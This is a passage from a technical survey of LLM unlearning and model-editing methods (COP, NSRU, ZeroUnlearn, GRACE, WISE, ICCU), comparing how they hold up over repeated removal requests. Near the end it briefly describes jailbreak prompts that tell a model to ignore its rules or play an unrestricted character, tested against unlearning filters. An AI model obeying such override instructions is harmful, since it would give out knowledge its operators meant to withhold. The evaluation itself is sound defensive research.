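Zare Zade and colleagues tested streams of only nine or ten requests, but these removed a great deal of data. Their method, attention smoothing, makes a copy of the model and flattens its attention, so that each token draws more evenly on the earlier ones. The copy becomes much less certain of names and other facts than of words such as "is" and "the". The original model then learns to imitate the copy on the forget set while training on the retain set. When they removed 20 authors in one request, utility fell only from 0.76 to 0.74.

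In one stream, each request removed 20 of the original 200 authors, leaving 20 after nine requests. Gradient ascent collapsed immediately in every stream. The other methods had more trouble maintaining their scores as the number of retained authors shrank, but this mixes any damage from the updates with the effect of having less data to train on.

They scored each step by averaging utility and forgetting, which can hide a collapse. In their single-request tests, an untouched model scored 39.5 out of 100. DPO with a retain loss scored 38.6 after removing ten authors, although the model's utility was zero.

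The table compares the lengths of the removal streams with two long runs of insertion.

| Study | Task | Requests or updates | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belieni and colleagues | Removal | 5 | 40 questions | 200 |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | Removal | 5 | 80 questions | 400 |
| Zare Zade and colleagues | Removal | 10 | 40 or 200 questions | 400 or 2,000 |
| Zare Zade and colleagues | Removal | 9 | 400 questions | 3,600 |
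| Xu and colleagues | Removal | 300 | Fewer than 2 passages | Fewer than 600 |
| LyapLock | Insertion | 100 | 100 facts | 10,000 |
| Norm-anchor scaling | Insertion | 20,877 | 1 fact | 20,877 |

The stream of 300 is the longest by number of requests, and Xu and colleagues believe they were the first to reach that length. Their dataset contains 600 passages, including those to be kept, so without repeats the requests must average fewer than two passages each. The stream has three times as many requests as LyapLock's run had updates, but it removed far less material than LyapLock wrote. The run with norm-anchor scaling was about 70 times as long.

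A removal method that is stable after 300 requests could still fail later. MEMIT kept GPT-J usable for more than 1,000 single edits before the abrupt phase, so an experiment that stopped at 300 would have missed it. But MEMIT broke LLaMA3 after about ten rounds of 100 facts, so a short stream can be enough to show collapse if each step is large.

A removal request is also a larger operation than an edit. In tests by Belieni and colleagues, the standard gradient methods took about 20 training steps per request and could change every layer. FIT trains a quarter of the layers, while MEMIT changes six matrices in GPT-J once each. Five requests of gradient training might therefore move the weights as far as hundreds of edits, or less far, and we can't tell which from the number of requests. Most of the removal methods also train on retained data at every step, which could postpone a collapse or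 partly reverse it.

A direct comparison of editing and removal is missing. Researchers could take the stream of CounterFact prompts on which MEMIT and AlphaEdit collapsed, replace every new answer with a refusal, and apply the edits to the same model with the same settings. Only the target would differ, so any change in the point of collapse would come from removal. Measuring weight drift and MMLU scores for gradient methods on the same prompts would then make the two kinds of method comparable.

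## Projection constraints for repeated removal

AlphaEdit confines each insertion to directions that the protected knowledge hardly uses. In 2026, four research groups built similar constraints for removal, but they did not all protect the same thing. Someone deleting facts may want to protect the knowledge that should stay, preserve earlier removals, or keep the old answer absent.

Protecting retained knowledge and protecting earlier removals both lead to AlphaEdit's condition, that a change Δ to a layer's weights W must satisfy Δx = 0 for every protected input x. The protected inputs come from retained texts in the first case and from texts the model has already forgotten in the second. Keeping the old answer out requires a constraint on outputs. If m is the output that used to carry the answer, the new weights W′ must satisfy m⊤W′ = 0, so that no input can produce a component along m.

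### How a finished removal can drift

Suppose a model forgot the location of the Space Needle at the first request, and the second request concerns another landmark. Training for the second request changes weights that the first removal depends on. Belieni and colleagues describe two possible problems. Training on the retained data may make the old answer more probable again, partly undoing the removal. Or the new forgetting steps may make the old answer even less probable than the first request required, which reduces utility for no benefit. ALKN is meant to prevent similar overshooting, but for answers that a later request targets rather than those already removed.

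Their method, Continual Orthogonal Projection (COP), starts from the requirement that every finished removal stay where it was. Write L_i for the forget loss of request i and θ_i for the weights at the end of that request. During request k, the weights θ should satisfy

$$\big|L_i(\theta)-L_i(\theta_i)\big|\le\epsilon_i\qquad\text{for every } i<k$$

where ε_i is a small tolerance. With NPO, the reference model inside L_i has to remain the one used at request i, since otherwise the loss itself changes.

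The operator cannot check this condition directly because the texts of earlier requests are gone. For a small weight change, however, L_i changes by approximately the inner product of the change with the gradient of L_i, so it is enough to keep that product at zero. Consider one layer, with gradient G_i and weight change Δ. Because the gradient is a sum of products of an output derivative and an input, the inner product becomes

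$$\langle G_i,\Delta\rangle=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{z}\delta(z)^{\top}\,\Delta\,x(z)$$

Here z runs over the tokens of the n_i forgotten examples, x(z) is the layer's input at token z, and δ(z) is the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If Δx(z) = 0 for every token, the sum is zero whatever the derivatives are. The operator therefore needs to store only the layer's inputs, and the same protection holds for any differentiable loss.

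This condition is stricter than necessary, since the terms could also cancel one another, but it saves a lot of storage. For a matrix with 2,048 inputs and outputs, one gradient has about 4.2 million entries, while 256 input directions have about 524,000 in total.

COP stores these directions as the columns of a matrix V, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. It then replaces each gradient G by its unprotected part and takes an ordinary step with learning rate η:

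$$\tilde G=G\,(I-VV^{\top}),\qquad W\leftarrow W-\eta\,\tilde G$$

G includes the gradient of the retain loss, so training on retained data cannot restore a deleted answer along the protected directions. But it also cannot repair other knowledge along those directions.

After each request, COP runs the forget set through the updated model once and collects the inputs to every layer. It subtracts the part of these inputs that V already covers and applies a singular value decomposition to the rest. It keeps the fewest directions that account for a set share of the remaining squared length, between 90% and 99%, with at most 256 directions per request in the main experiments. COP then adds these directions to V, after which the forgotten texts are no longer needed.

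### When the protection is exact

The argument so far holds only for small steps, but Belieni and colleagues also prove an exact result. If every layer input of a forgotten example z lay in the protected subspace when request i ended, then

$$f_{\theta_k}(z)=f_{\theta_i}(z)\qquad\text{for every } k\ge i$$

where f is the model's output. The size and number of later steps do not matter. The proof follows the example through the network. The tokens are the same as before, so the first layer receives the same input. Its weights have changed only in directions that this input does not use, so it returns the same output, and the next layer again receives the same input, and so on to the end.

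The theorem has three conditions, and the experiments relax all of them.

1. The weight change actually applied must be zero on the protected inputs. Projecting the gradient does not guarantee this with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Take the protected input (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient (1, 0). The projected gradient is (0.64, −0.48), which is orthogonal to the input. Adam's first step moves both entries by the same amount, in the direction (1, −1), and this has a product of −0.2 with the protected input. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, also changes protected outputs.
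2. Every trainable parameter must belong to a projected matrix. In the experiments, the word embeddings and the scaling factors of the normalisation layers were trainable but not projected.
3. Every layer input of the example must lie in the protected subspace. COP's compression discards part of each input, and rephrased versions of a forgotten question were never in the subspace.

The theorem's guarantee also covers whatever state the removal reached. If the first request only suppressed an answer, the answer would stay suppressed but not erased, even in a perfectly protected model.

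### What COP preserved and what it cost

Belieni and colleagues removed ten of TOFU's invented authors in five requests of two each. They combined COP with four objectives, each of which also trained on retained data, so their "gradient ascent" is what other papers call gradient difference. The table gives results for Llama-3.2-1B. Before the first request, utility was 0.599 and exact memorisation (the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly given the preceding ones) was 0.97.

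| Objective | Utility after request 1: alone | With COP | Utility after request 5: alone | With COP | Memorisation after request 5: alone | With COP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 | 0.526 | 0.159 | 0.461 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| NPO | 0.584 | 0.575 | 0.496 | 0.532 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO | 0.537 | 0.535 | 0.463 | 0.517 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Refusal training | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.037 | 0.465 | 0.49 | 0.59 |

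With COP, gradient ascent reduced utility by 0.073 at the first request and by only 0.065 over the next four. Without COP, the later requests reduced utility by 0.365. COP therefore does little to reduce the utility lost in a single removal, but it largely prevents that loss from compounding over repeated removals.

The table does not always isolate the effect of the projection, because Belieni and colleagues chose the best settings for each variant separately. COP has nothing to protect during the first request, so two runs with the same settings should score almost the same after it. This holds for the gradient ascent runs but not for the refusal runs, so the refusal run with COP probably used different settings, and some of its advantage may come from them. On Llama-3.2-3B, however, the refusal runs matched after the first request (0.634 and 0.635) and ended at 0.056 without COP and 0.477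 with it. That comparison isolates the effect of the projection much better, and the projection still prevented a collapse.

Forgetting is weaker with COP. On the 3B model, gradient ascent alone reduced the ROUGE score on forgotten answers to 0.07, compared with 0.38 with COP. Exact memorisation was 0.12 without COP and 0.71 with it. Part of this difference arises because a ruined model also fails to reproduce the forgotten answers, so comparing runs at similar utility is fairer. On the 1B model, gradient ascent alone fell to a utility of 0.467 after two requests, with memorisation at 0.66. With COP, utility reached 0.461 only after five requests, with memorisation at 0.63. COP therefore handled more than twice as many requests for about the same loss of utility and the same degree of forgetting.

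It is harder to judge whether 0.63 is enough forgetting, because the tables don't include a model trained without these authors, which would show how much a model could guess about them.

COP also helped when the knowledge came from the model's original training. Belieni and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3.2-3B forget 20 real people from RWKU, four per request. With gradient ascent alone, utility collapsed to 0.004 at the fourth request and recovered to 0.366 at the fifth, while with COP it ended at 0.485. SimNPO ended at 0.620 alone and 0.720 with COP, with about equal forgetting. These utilities are inflated for every method because the model trained on some of the same questions that measure utility. Several scores ended above the starting value of 0.497.

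The evidence is still thin, with one random seed, models of at most 3 billion parameters and only five requests. Belieni and colleagues measured forgetting on the training questions and did not test whether a little further training brings the answers back. They warn against using COP as a certified deletion method. COP also keeps a compressed record of what the model forgot, which raises the same privacy question as keeping a history of earlier edits.

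COP might also work partly because any projection restricts the update. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen directions would test this, but Belieni and colleagues did not report such a test. They did vary the cap on new directions from 16 to 256 per request. Utility rose with the cap under every objective, most sharply for gradient ascent and refusal training, while the model's tendency to complete forgotten answers stayed nearly constant. These results fit their explanation, but they could also come from restricting the update in any directions.

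### Protecting retained knowledge

A projection can instead shield the knowledge that should stay. Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, apply this to LoRA, whose small added matrices form a product BA. Their method, NSRU, inserts a projector on the input side:

$$\Delta=s\,BA\,(I-UU^{\top})$$

Here s is a fixed scaling factor, and the columns of U are the main directions of the retained inputs. The projector is part of the formula for Δ, so it constrains the final weight change, and Adam cannot disturb it as it can in COP.

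To find U, Ju and colleagues take one vector per retained example at each chosen layer. On TOFU, this vector comes from the last token of the question. They compute at most 128 main directions and keep those that together account for 90% of the squared length captured by the computed set. Training then rewards a safe reply written in advance by another language model, penalises the original answer, and includes a retain loss.

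They removed ten TOFU authors from Llama-3.1-8B in a single request. The table shows what happened when they left out parts of the method. "Retained answers" is the ROUGE overlap with the true answers on retained questions, and "safe reply" is the ROUGE overlap with the intended reply on forgotten ones.

| Version | Model utility | Retained answers | Safe reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 0.626 | 0.980 | 0.074 |
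| NSRU | 0.686 | 0.963 | 0.482 |
| Without the projection | 0.612 | 0.902 | 0.356 |
| Without the retain loss | 0.000 | 0.297 | 0.354 |

The projection helped, but the retain loss helped far more. With the projection and no retain loss, utility fell to zero. This may be because the projection used only one vector per question, which left the inputs at every other token unprotected. An operator who no longer has the retain data should not expect such a projector to replace the retain loss.

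NSRU's forget quality was about 10⁻⁶, far below the usual passing threshold of 0.05, although the model could no longer reproduce the forgotten answers word for word. NPO passed at 0.088, but the model lost most of its utility. Methods with explicit replies will tend to score badly on this test because it gives high scores to models that behave as if they never saw the authors.

Ju and colleagues also tested NSRU on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 64% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%. All five competing methods reduced MMLU accuracy to 28% or less in the biology test. These methods ran with default or originally published settings, some of which may have been too strong for this model, so the gap probably overstates the benefit of NSRU.

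Neither experiment tested repeated requests. The closest evidence comes from *Null-Space-Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which made models that process both text and images forget what a person looks like while keeping written facts about that person. They fixed LoRA's input matrix A to the directions that retained images use least and trained only B, which they carried over from one request to the next. Over five requests, accuracy on retained images fell more slowly than with the competing methods.

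They also ran the control missing from the COP experiments. On one benchmark, randomly chosen directions gave 43.6% on retained images and 32.4% on forgotten ones, almost the same as no constraint (43.2% and 32.2%). The directions that retained images use least gave 45.0% and 29.6%. The choice of directions therefore matters, but here it changed the results by only one to three percentage points.

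### Ruling out the old answer

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, constrain the layer's outputs. For the facts to be removed, their method maps the keys K_f to a neutral target M_n, such as the output that makes the model end its text. It requires the new outputs to be orthogonal to M_f, the outputs that the layer currently returns for those keys. To preserve general knowledge, it uses keys K₀ and outputs M₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia entries.

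Instead of adding a change to W, ZeroUnlearn multiplies W from the left by a matrix D:

$$W'=DW,\qquad D=P\,(A+W)\,W^{\top}\big(W(B+I)W^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

with $A=M_nK_f^{\top}+M_0K_0^{\top}$ and $B=K_fK_f^{\top}+K_0K_0^{\top}$. The matrix P projects onto the vectors orthogonal to all the old outputs, so M_f⊤P = 0 and therefore M_f⊤W′ = 0.

This condition applies to every input, including those for facts the model should keep. The design therefore shifts the trade-off between forgetting and capacity without removing it, although Lin and colleagues describe the design as avoiding it. Suppose the old output for the Space Needle is (0.6, 0.8) and the output for Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, is (1, 0). The nearest output that the new matrix can return for Pike Place Market is (0.64, −0.48), which is 0.6 away from the original. The outputs for neighbouring facts are likely to change most,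 because they overlap most with the one being removed.

The method changes feed-forward matrices in three layers. The table shows Lin and colleagues' results from removing increasingly large sets of facts from Llama-3.2-3B, each set in one calculation. The "old answers" columns measure, in percent, how much the model still gives the answers it should forget. The other columns give its accuracy on facts it should keep. The untouched model's scores come from the set of 1,000 facts.

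| Facts removed | CounterFact: old answers (lower is better) | CounterFact: kept facts | zsRE: old answers (lower is better) | zsRE: kept facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 33.8 | 29.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 28.5 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 14.9 | 27.9 | 27.7 |
| 200 | 0.9 | 13.3 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | 12.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 |

On CounterFact, small removals worked almost perfectly, although neighbouring facts were already damaged at 50 removals. On zsRE, the model kept most of what it should have forgotten. Between 50 and 1,000 facts, its scores on the old answers and on the facts it was meant to keep both fell by about seven points, so the lower score at 1,000 came from the model getting worse at answering rather than from better forgetting. Results on RWKU were similar to those on zsRE, with the score for old answers falling only from 39.7 to 35.7 on the first of its three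 question sets.

The choice between ZeroUnlearn and AlphaEdit depends on whether the operator cares more about forgetting or about preserving related knowledge. After 50 CounterFact removals from Qwen3-4B, the score for old answers fell from 14.4 to 0.0 with ZeroUnlearn and to 0.6 with AlphaEdit. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 12.8 to 9.4 with ZeroUnlearn and to 12.5 with AlphaEdit.

For larger sets, Lin and colleagues offer a variant trained by gradient descent. It adds a change to W, uses an AlphaEdit-style projector to protect retained knowledge, and penalizes outputs that are not orthogonal to the old ones. With 1,000 CounterFact facts on Llama-3.2-3B, it reduced the score for the old answers to 0.0, compared with 1.4 for AlphaEdit, and to 5.1 on reworded prompts, compared with 10.2. It again did worse than AlphaEdit on neighbouring facts, scoring 12.4 against 15.7.

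An output constraint may leave the same fact in other layers, and Lin and colleagues did not try to recover the answers by further training. The constraint still seems closer to erasure than a refusal target does, because the edited matrix can no longer produce the old vector.

They also did not apply the method twice to the same model, and the formula does not allow it as written. After the first removal, M_f⊤W′ = 0, so the matrix W′(B + I)W′⊤, which the second removal needs to invert, has no inverse. An operator could use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the missing directions. But the second projector would still cover only the outputs of the second request, so the new target could bring back part of the first answer unless the operator also stored the old outputs.

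### When the room runs out

Every protected direction is one that later updates cannot use. The four methods differ in how fast they use up this room.

| Method | What it protects | Room used | Longest stream tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP, Belieni and colleagues | Earlier removals | Up to 256 input directions per request | 5 requests |
| NSRU, Ju and colleagues | Retained knowledge | Up to 128 input directions, once | 1 request |
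| Image method, Wang and colleagues | Retained knowledge | A fixed set, chosen once | 5 requests |
| ZeroUnlearn, Lin and colleagues | Absence of the old answer | Up to 1 output direction per fact | 1 request |

COP protects at most 256 additional directions in each layer per request. In a layer with 2,048 inputs, the protected subspace could fill the whole input space after eight requests, and no update could then change that layer. The experiments stopped well short of this limit, since their five requests could have protected at most 1,280 directions, or 62% of such a layer's input space. A layer with 8,192 inputs could reach the limit after 32 requests.

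These are worst cases, because requests with similar inputs share directions and the subspace then grows more slowly. But if a new request is so similar to earlier ones that its inputs already lie in the protected subspace, its projected gradient is zero, and that layer cannot help to remove the requested information even if it has many free directions. This could happen when someone asks a company to delete their address and later their telephone number, because the two requests share the tokens of the person's name.

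Updates also become harder before the free dimensions run out because, as with AlphaEdit, the weight change needed for an exact result grows as the free part of the input shrinks. If an input pointed in a random direction and every request used its full 256 dimensions, the free part after five requests would be 61% of its original length, and the change would have to be 1.6 times as large. After seven requests, the change would have to be 2.8 times as large. Larger changes cause more weight drift, which the projection was supposed to make harmless.

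A lower cap on directions per request postpones the limit, but utility was lower with smaller caps. With 16 directions per request, a layer with 2,048 inputs has room for at least 128 requests, while the longest removal stream has 300. Combining many people's requests into one also postpones the limit, because the cap applies to each request regardless of size. However, the same 256 directions then have to cover more text, so more of it goes unprotected.

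ZeroUnlearn is limited by the number of facts it removes, because removing n facts from a layer with d outputs can reduce the output space to as few as d − n dimensions. In a layer with 3,072 outputs, removing 1,000 facts at once could eliminate about a third of the dimensions, and the layer would have to represent every retained fact in the rest. If successive removals used a pseudo-inverse and preserved only the layer's current outputs, the lost dimensions would largely add up. For this reason, Lin and colleagues present the closed-form version as suited to small numbers of facts.

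NSRU and the image method have no such limit, because the retained knowledge stays the same after each removal. But neither method prevents a later removal from disturbing an earlier one, and in the image method every request retrains the same matrix B.

In model editing, the same dilemma appears as knowledge leakage, which occurs because AlphaEdit leaves slightly used directions free. The removal methods COP and NSRU also discard small components. If COP keeps 99% of an input's squared length, 10% of its length is still exposed. NSRU keeps 90% of the squared length, which leaves at least 32% of the length exposed on average. A leak in AlphaEdit only damages knowledge that should stay, but a leak in COP can also restore a deleted answer.

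Belieni and colleagues acknowledge that this drift can accumulate over later requests, but they did not measure it. An experimenter could measure it the same way as leakage in editing, by keeping the forgotten texts for testing and recording how far each layer's outputs for them had moved after every request. BetaEdit's penalty on changes along the slightly used directions may also carry over to COP, which has no such penalty. COP could weight the penalty by how strongly the forgotten inputs use each discarded direction, but the operator would have to store more about the deleted texts.

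## Side memories, for insertion and for removal

Projection methods use up free directions because every request changes the same weights. A side memory avoids this by leaving the original weights unchanged and keeping all changes in a separate store. A router sends each input either to the store or to the original layer.

### GRACE and its list of exceptions

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attach such a store to one layer of the model. Each entry has three parts:

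- The key is the vector that entered the layer at the last token of the prompt when the model made the mistake.
- The value is the vector that the layer should return instead. GRACE finds it with 100 steps of gradient descent while all the model's weights stay frozen.
- The radius sets how far another input may lie from the key and still trigger the entry.

For an input h, GRACE looks up the nearest key k_i and compares the distance with that entry's radius ε_i:

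$$\text{output}(h)=\begin{cases}v_i & \text{if } \|h-k_i\|<\epsilon_i\\ f(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here v_i is the stored value and f is the original layer. Suppose an editor wants to change the model's answer for the Space Needle's location to "Paris". If no existing key lies near the prompt's key, GRACE adds an entry with a default radius. If a nearby entry already leads to "Paris", GRACE widens that entry's radius and adds nothing. If a nearby entry leads to another answer, GRACE adds a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys, so their regions do not overlap.

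Edits with the same answer can therefore share an entry. On a small question-answering model with 60 million parameters, Hartvigsen and colleagues stored 1,000 corrections in 137 entries, which took up 0.35% as much space as the model. On GPT2-XL, where each correction was a different sentence, 1,392 corrections needed 1,341 entries. GPT2-XL's perplexity on ordinary web text was 15.98 before these edits and 15.84 after them, but 30.28 after ROME made the same edits. In a separate test, the small model ran 1.32 times slower with GRACE, and the delay did not increase as the store grew to about 4,500 entries.

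Reworded questions often triggered the right entry in the small model, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, found that they rarely did in Llama-2-7B. After 1,000 edits from zsRE, GRACE gave the right answer to 93% of the edited questions but only 8% of the reworded ones. The researchers suggest that the last token's vector represents meaning poorly in models that generate text, so the vectors for two versions of a question can be far apart.

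The radii also shrink as the store grows. If a new key is added at a distance of 1 from an old one and has a different answer, both radii become 0.5. If a third key, also with a different answer, is then added 0.4 from the old one, the old radius falls to 0.2. A rewording 0.3 from the old key triggers the old entry before the third edit but not after it.

Small radii may not explain the whole failure. A reworded question that triggers no entry gets the unedited model's answer, and unedited Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on this dataset. If the scores of 0.36 and 0.08 are comparable, some reworded questions triggered the wrong entry.

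### WISE and its second copy of a layer

Wang and colleagues wanted a store that generalises in the way trained weights do. WISE handles a stream of edits in four steps:

1. It copies W, the second feed-forward matrix of one layer in the upper part of the model. Only the copy, W′, will change.
2. It divides the edits into groups, two by default, and gives each group its own version of W′. Each group may change only a random 20% of the entries, and ordinary gradient descent trains these entries to give the new answers.
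3. It merges the versions. For each entry, WISE discards negligible changes, picks the sign that prevails among the groups, and averages the changes with that sign. If one group raised an entry by 0.3, another lowered it by 0.1 and the positive sign prevails, the merged change is 0.3.
4. It routes each input to W or W′ with a test that needs no separate classifier.

When two groups each train a random 20% of the entries, they share only about 4%, so few of their changes can conflict. Some overlap seems to help, since the best results across different numbers of groups came when all groups shared about 3% of the entries. Wang and colleagues suggest that these shared entries anchor the merge.

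The router compares the outputs of the two matrices for the layer's current key k:

$$\text{output}(k)=\begin{cases}W'k & \text{if } \|(W'-W)k\|>\epsilon\\ Wk & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold ε is the smallest difference that any edited question produced. To separate edited questions from unrelated ones, the training loss includes a term that pushes the difference above 20 for edits and below 5 for a sample of unrelated text. A variant called WISE-Retrieve keeps several copies of the matrix and uses the one that gives the largest difference.

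The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on zsRE. The last column averages the three scores after 3,000 edits.

| Method | Edited questions, 1,000 edits | Reworded questions, 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers unchanged, 1,000 edits | Average, 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, one edit at a time | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | – |
| MEMIT, one batch | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
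| WISE, one merged copy | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

WISE is the only method in the table that did reasonably well on all three tests, but it still lost edits. Its score on edited questions was 0.98 after a single edit. With several copies, its average after 3,000 edits was 0.73. That average would have been 0.82 if the router had always picked the right copy, so routing errors lowered it by 0.09.

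WISE with one merged copy adds a constant 0.64% to the model's parameters and slows it by about 3%. GRACE grows with each entry, which holds a key, a value and a radius, or 8,193 numbers in Llama-2-7B. If every edit needed its own entry, GRACE's store would outgrow WISE's copy after about 5,500 edits, and after a million edits it would be larger than the model itself.

### Why the model cannot drift, and what can still fail

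When the router sends an input to the original weights, the model gives exactly the answer it gave before any edit, however many edits have been made, because those weights never change. Damage to general abilities can only come from inputs that the router diverts to the store by mistake. If it diverts a share p of the questions in a general test, accuracy can fall by at most p, even if the store answers every diverted question wrongly.

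Mistakes can add up as the store grows. If each GRACE entry wrongly applies to one unrelated question in 100,000, a thousand entries affect at most 1% of unrelated questions and ten thousand affect at most 10%. But one entry's mistakes do not make another entry worse, so the damage cannot compound as it does in repeatedly edited weights.

WISE is less well protected than GRACE because it stores edits in W′, a copy of the matrix W that keeps changing. This drift may be why older edits fade. It could also affect the router, since ‖(W′−W)k‖ tends to grow for every input as W′ moves away from W. The router's threshold is a minimum over all edits, so it tends to fall as more arrive. Both effects would send more unrelated questions to the copy, but this had not happened after 3,000 edits, when unrelated answers were still unchanged.

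However, that test was easy because the unrelated questions came from a general collection, including one about who wins football's Golden Boot after a tie. A router that can separate such a question from an edit about the Space Needle may still wrongly match a question about Pike Place Market to that edit.

The router's sensitivity is also a trade-off. When Wang and colleagues trained WISE without the routing term, the score on edited questions after 1,000 edits rose from 0.77 to 0.84, but the share of unrelated answers that stayed unchanged fell from 1.00 to 0.72.

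### Storing refusals instead of facts

A side memory for removal only has to return refusals. GRACE shrinks its radii only when neighbouring entries have different answers, so if every entry leads to the same refusal, a nearby request widens an existing radius instead. The store would then stay small, and the main danger would be refusing too much. This prediction follows from GRACE's rules, but it does not explain why GRACE removed so little in *Editing as Unlearning*, where WISE did better.

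Methods designed for removal take three approaches. O³, which Gao and colleagues introduced in 2025, freezes the model and trains a single LoRA adapter on all requests. Belieni and colleagues explain that a detector measures how much each question resembles the forgotten data and scales the adapter's effect accordingly. Questions that don't resemble the forgotten data get the original model's answer.

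CURaTE, by Bae, Lee and Yang (2026), uses a model that turns sentences into vectors to compare each question with stored removal requests. It refuses to answer if the question is similar enough to a stored request, and it needs no adapter.

*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) replaces the stored requests with written rules. For each request, it groups the texts to be forgotten by similarity and has a language model write one rule per group. One rule covers users asking for detailed instructions on making hazardous chemical or biological agents. ICCU then discards the texts and keeps only the rules and each group's average vector (its centroid).

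ICCU checks a new question in two stages. It first measures the question's distance to the nearest centroid, and if the question is too far away, the model answers normally. Otherwise, the language model checks whether the question matches any of the three nearest rules. In one version, this check is a separate call before the model answers. In another, the model produces a verdict and a draft answer in the same call, and the system replaces the draft with a refusal if a rule matches. The second version takes less compute, but the model still writes out the answer it was supposed to forget.

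### How often the routers err

Belieni and colleagues ran O³ through the same five requests that they used for COP. The exact memorisation scores cover all requests so far.

| Test | Score | Untouched model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B | Utility | 0.599 | 0.598 | 0.598 | 0.597 | 0.595 | 0.576 |
| TOFU, Llama-3.2-1B | Exact memorisation | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
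| RWKU, Llama-3.2-3B | Utility | 0.497 | 0.273 | 0.197 | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.062 |
| RWKU, Llama-3.2-3B | Exact memorisation | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

On TOFU, O³ preserved almost all of the model's utility but forgot little. Belieni and colleagues attribute both results to the detector, because the original model answers every question that the detector misses. The exact memorisation measure may exaggerate the failure, because it supplies the true beginning of the answer, and a model that would refuse at the first word can often continue correctly from there. But O³ also forgot little when the model wrote its own answers. Their ROUGE overlap with the true answers was still 0.30 after the fifth request, compared with 0.02 for plain refusal training.

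On RWKU, the reverse happened. The model gave few of the forgotten answers, with a ROUGE score of 0.03, but it lost most of its utility. All the questions are short and about famous people, so the detector probably mistook questions about people the model should remember for questions about those it should forget. The adapter could not correct these mistakes because it had trained only on refusals.

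These results probably understate what O³ can do, because Belieni and colleagues ran its detector on RWKU with the settings for TOFU. Their utility score is also a harmonic mean, which a single very low component pulls towards zero. The model could therefore have scored low by refusing questions about other famous people, even if it still answered questions on general facts.

Pan and Wang tested O³ on the hazardous knowledge in WMDP. Its accuracy on the forgotten subjects fell to between 23% and 27%, about what guessing gives, but the MMLU score of Qwen3-14B also fell, from 74.7% to 61.9%. Because the original weights were frozen, the adapter must have changed the answers to at least 12.8% of the MMLU questions. On the same model, ICCU refused at least 94% of the questions in each hazardous subject and 3.3% of the MMLU questions. Those refusals could lower the MMLU score by at most 3.3 points,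 and it fell by 1.6 points, to 73.1%.

The check against the rules matters as much as the check against the centroids. On MMLU, Llama-3-8B refused 5.0% of questions when ICCU used only the centroids, 27.4% with only the rules, and 3.1% with both. The centroids also save time, because ICCU doesn't have to check most harmless questions against the rules.

Pan and Wang also built a longer stream from TOFU. They removed 100 invented authors in 20 requests and kept the other 100 for testing. Adding new rules changed the refusal rate for any earlier request by at most 0.02. False refusals rose from 2% after the first request to 5% by the twelfth, then stayed at or below 5%. One would expect this slow accumulation of errors, without collapse, from a frozen model with a growing store. But the stream covered only 2,000 forgotten questions, while the longest editing runs have inserted tens of thousands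 of facts.

Longer streams of requests could be harder for ICCU to handle because of how it sets its distance limit. For each request, it finds the distance that covers 95% of the texts to be forgotten, then applies the largest of these distances to all requests. A single request with widely scattered texts would therefore loosen the limit for all the others, and the rules would have to filter out the extra false alarms.

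Translation and jailbreak prompts also did little to weaken ICCU's refusals. After Pan and Wang translated TOFU questions into French, Portuguese or Russian, ICCU still refused at least 92% of the forgotten ones. A trained classifier did as well as ICCU on English questions but refused only 11% to 20% of the Russian ones. Two common jailbreaks, which wrap a question in instructions to ignore the rules or to play an unrestricted character, lowered ICCU's refusal rate by at most 3 percentage points.

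These attacks all ask for the forgotten fact directly. A question such as "Which landmarks should I visit in Seattle?" does not mention the Space Needle and may lie far from any stored request about its location, so the model could reveal the fact in its answer. An operator could reduce this risk by checking answers as well as questions. Pan and Wang mention an earlier filter by Thaker and colleagues that worked on the model's output.

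### The fact that stays in the weights

The main objection to using side memories for removal is that they suppress the answer but leave the fact in the original weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the store and recover every suppressed answer, without further training or an attack. WISE keeps its edits in a separate copy, so an editor can discard a mistaken edit without changing the original model, which is an advantage when correcting facts but a serious weakness when deleting them.

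One reply is that users of a hosted model never see the weights. They can only send text to a system that always applies the router, so they would have to get around the router to recover a fact it hides. For them, a good router may protect a fact as well as a change to the weights does, since typed text was enough to recover many old facts from edited models.

Pan and Wang also argue that methods that change the weights often only suppress knowledge too, so a little further training brings it back. The attacks on edited models support this claim, but it mostly weakens the case for the alternatives. An attacker still has to train something to undo a weight edit, but can undo a side memory just by leaving it out. A method that really erased a fact would be better than both.

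The strongest argument for side memories is that they do no cumulative damage. An operator who handles thousands of requests by changing the weights risks collapse, and nobody has tested such a long stream of removals. With a side memory, the operator need only watch two error rates, both easy to measure at any time: the share of questions about forgotten material that get through and the share of ordinary questions that the model refuses. A mistaken request is also easy to reverse. With ICCU, the operator deletes its rules.

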